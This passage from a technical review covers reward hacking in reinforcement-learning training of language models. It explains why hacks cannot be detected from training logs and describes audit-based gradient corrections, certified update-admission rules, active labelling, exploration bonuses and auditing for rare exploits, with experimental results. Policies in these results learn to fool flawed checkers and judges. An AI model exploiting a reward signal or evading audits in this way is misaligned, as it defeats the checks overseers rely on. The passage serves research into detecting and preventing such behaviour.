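The proof that hacks can't be detected from the logs compares two cases with the same prompts, check, starting policy and random draws. Every response the check accepts is correct in the first case, but some are hacks in the second. The check returns the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and produces the same responses. The logs are therefore identical at every step, including all probabilities and gradients, and any alarm computed from them must go off in both cases or in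 neither.

By the same reasoning, no fix is guaranteed to work. If an adjustment based on the logs makes some accepted responses less likely, there is another case with identical logs in which those responses are correct. This also applies to a KL penalty.

Outside knowledge can overcome these limits on guarantees. An unfamiliarity detector, for example, relies on the outside assumption that scores are less reliable far from the labelled data. This assumption may well be right, but the training record is not enough to confirm it.

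Audits can, because they add labels. Moya and colleagues use audited hacks to estimate ∇p_H, the direction in parameter space that makes hacks more likely. Moving straight against it could also suppress correct responses that have similar gradients. They therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient g:

u = −λ · (∇p_H − ((∇p_H · g)/‖g‖²) · g).

Here λ sets the strength. Because g = ∇p_G + ∇p_H and u is perpendicular to g, whatever probability a small step along u takes from hacks goes to correct responses. If the audits include every hack the policy produces and the correction stays strong enough, then at training time t

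h(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · h(0) + (D/(4λκ)) · (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where κ measures how effective the correction is and D limits the pressure toward hacks from the reward. Under constant pressure, the bound approaches D/(4λκ), not zero.

The test used a 500-million-parameter model that had to replace digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted answer and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. The test favoured audits, however, because hacks made up 30% of the examples used to prepare the model, copying the hint was an obvious way to produce one, and the audits never gave a wrong label.

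### Admitting updates under a risk budget

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies abstention to the update itself. An update is harmful if it points in the wrong direction, for example by making a wrong answer more likely. Clipping or down-weighting shrinks such an update but doesn't change its direction, so the method first decides whether to use the update at all.

The decision depends on a score that summarizes how trustworthy the verifier's signals look. The method accepts an update with a high score and abstains on one with a low score. For scores in between, it queries a second verifier while the budget lasts, and accepts the update only if the second verifier agrees with sufficient confidence. If the second verifier disagrees, the method abstains rather than reversing the update.

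To choose the cut-offs, the researchers run m candidate rules on n calibration updates and record every decision before looking at the correct labels. If ρ is the largest acceptable share of harmful updates among those admitted, a rule qualifies when

(harmful updates / n) − ρ · (admitted updates / n) + √(ln(3m/δ) / (2n)) ≤ 0.

Similar limits apply to the number of appeals and the share of updates admitted. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the limits hold for every candidate rule at once, even though each appeal uses up budget and so affects later decisions. The method picks the qualifying rule with the highest guaranteed share of admitted updates. If no rule qualifies, it abstains on everything.

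They trained an 800-million-parameter model on GSM8K maths problems with ρ = 8% and three random seeds.

| Method | Test accuracy | Harmful share of admitted updates | Updates admitted | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 70.5% | 9.1% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Admit at random | 69.8% | 9.6% | 41% | 1.01 |
| Certified rule without appeals | 73.2% | 7.5% | 32% | 1.04 |
| Certified rule with appeals | 74.1% | 7.0% | 41% | 1.16 |
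| Second verifier on every update | 73.5% | 6.7% | 74% | 1.38 |

Random selection did not help, so the gain came from choosing the right updates, not from making fewer. Most of the gain came from the cut-off alone, and appeals added 0.9 points. When the researchers varied the verifier's errors, the method met its risk target in 57 of 60 runs.

The certificate needs a lot of labels. Harmful updates were about 2.9% of all updates in the winning row, and the limit, 8% of the admitted share, is 3.3%, so the margin is 0.4 percentage points. If the calibration data looked the same, the formula would require roughly 95,000 labelled updates, even for a single candidate rule with δ = 0.1. Labelling that many is feasible for maths problems with known answers but not for essays that people have to read.

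The certificate may also no longer hold when the data change. On a different set of maths problems, the share of harmful updates was 10.7% with the old certificate and 7.4% after recalibration. A low share of harmful updates also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the remaining errors might all push in the same direction and the method masks the updates it declines.

### Retraining and active choice of labels

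An audit corrects one update, while retraining on a label can improve the scores of many later responses. The example in the section on distance has 400 comparisons along the first axis and 4 along the second. Adding one comparison along the second axis lowers the uncertainty of every response in that direction from 0.5 to 0.45, while adding one along the first axis changes almost nothing.

In active learning, the developer labels the cases that should teach the model most. The most uncertain response may be gibberish that the policy will hardly ever produce again, so the developer should also consider how often similar responses occur. Calibration still requires a separate random sample, because cases chosen this way are a poor guide to the overall error rate.

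Xu and colleagues used each verdict for a single update and called retraining the natural next step. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that retrained a judge on meaningless outputs it had wrongly approved. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong approvals during policy training fell from 655 to 42. But a fresh search found new outputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining was not enough. In another experiment the paper describes, a model trained on its own majority answers. Labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when those problems were targeted, but not when they were chosen at random.

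### Exploration bonuses

A pessimistic policy produces few unfamiliar responses for labellers to judge. An exploration bonus reverses the penalty on uncertainty by training the policy on r + c·u, where r is the reward model's score, u is its uncertainty, and c is a positive constant. This encourages the policy to produce unfamiliar responses, much as similar bonuses help an agent discover hidden rewards.

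Suppose a familiar response is worth 1, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With c = 1, the unfamiliar response gets 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the policy starts to produce it. If labeling then raises the number of relevant comparisons from 4 to 100, the uncertainty falls to 0.1. If the estimate is still 0.8, the total is now 0.9 and the policy returns to the familiar response. If the labels instead show that the unfamiliar response is worth 2, the policy keeps producing it because it is better than the familiar one.

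Without labels, the uncertainty stays at 0.5, and the policy keeps earning the bonus for responses that are hard to judge. A bonus therefore makes sense only when labels follow quickly and the reward model learns from them. A safer option is to train a separate copy of the policy with the bonus, use it only to collect responses for labelling, and train the main policy without the bonus.

### Rare errors and fallible judges

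Random audits easily miss rare errors. If one response in 1,000 contains a certain exploit, 100 audits have a 90% chance of missing it. It takes about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training may make the exploit more common and so easier to find, but by then the policy has already learned it.

Auditing only declined responses leaves a larger gap, because it never tests the reward model's confident scores. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) addresses this in a system that accepts, rejects or escalates answers. The system sends every uncertain answer to a trusted source, along with a small random share of the answers it confidently accepts or rejects. If that share is 5%, each wrong acceptance found this way counts as 20 when the system adjusts its cut-off. Without these checks, a system whose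 cut-off is too lenient could keep accepting wrong answers indefinitely.

The judge can also be wrong. The audit correction is unbiased with respect to the judge's score, so if the judge gives an exploit 0.9 when it deserves 0.2, the average update uses 0.9. Adding more judges may not help much. *Checking the Checkers* cites a measurement in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent ones. People make mistakes too. The same review reports errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgments on steps in maths solutions.

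Even perfect judgments may come too late if they are too infrequent. *Checking the Checkers* describes controlled experiments in which a policy could earn reward for wrong answers by including a certain word. Replacing the faulty reward with the true one every tenth step was enough to make progress slower where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a full collapse required the true reward every second step, and even then the policy kept using the word.
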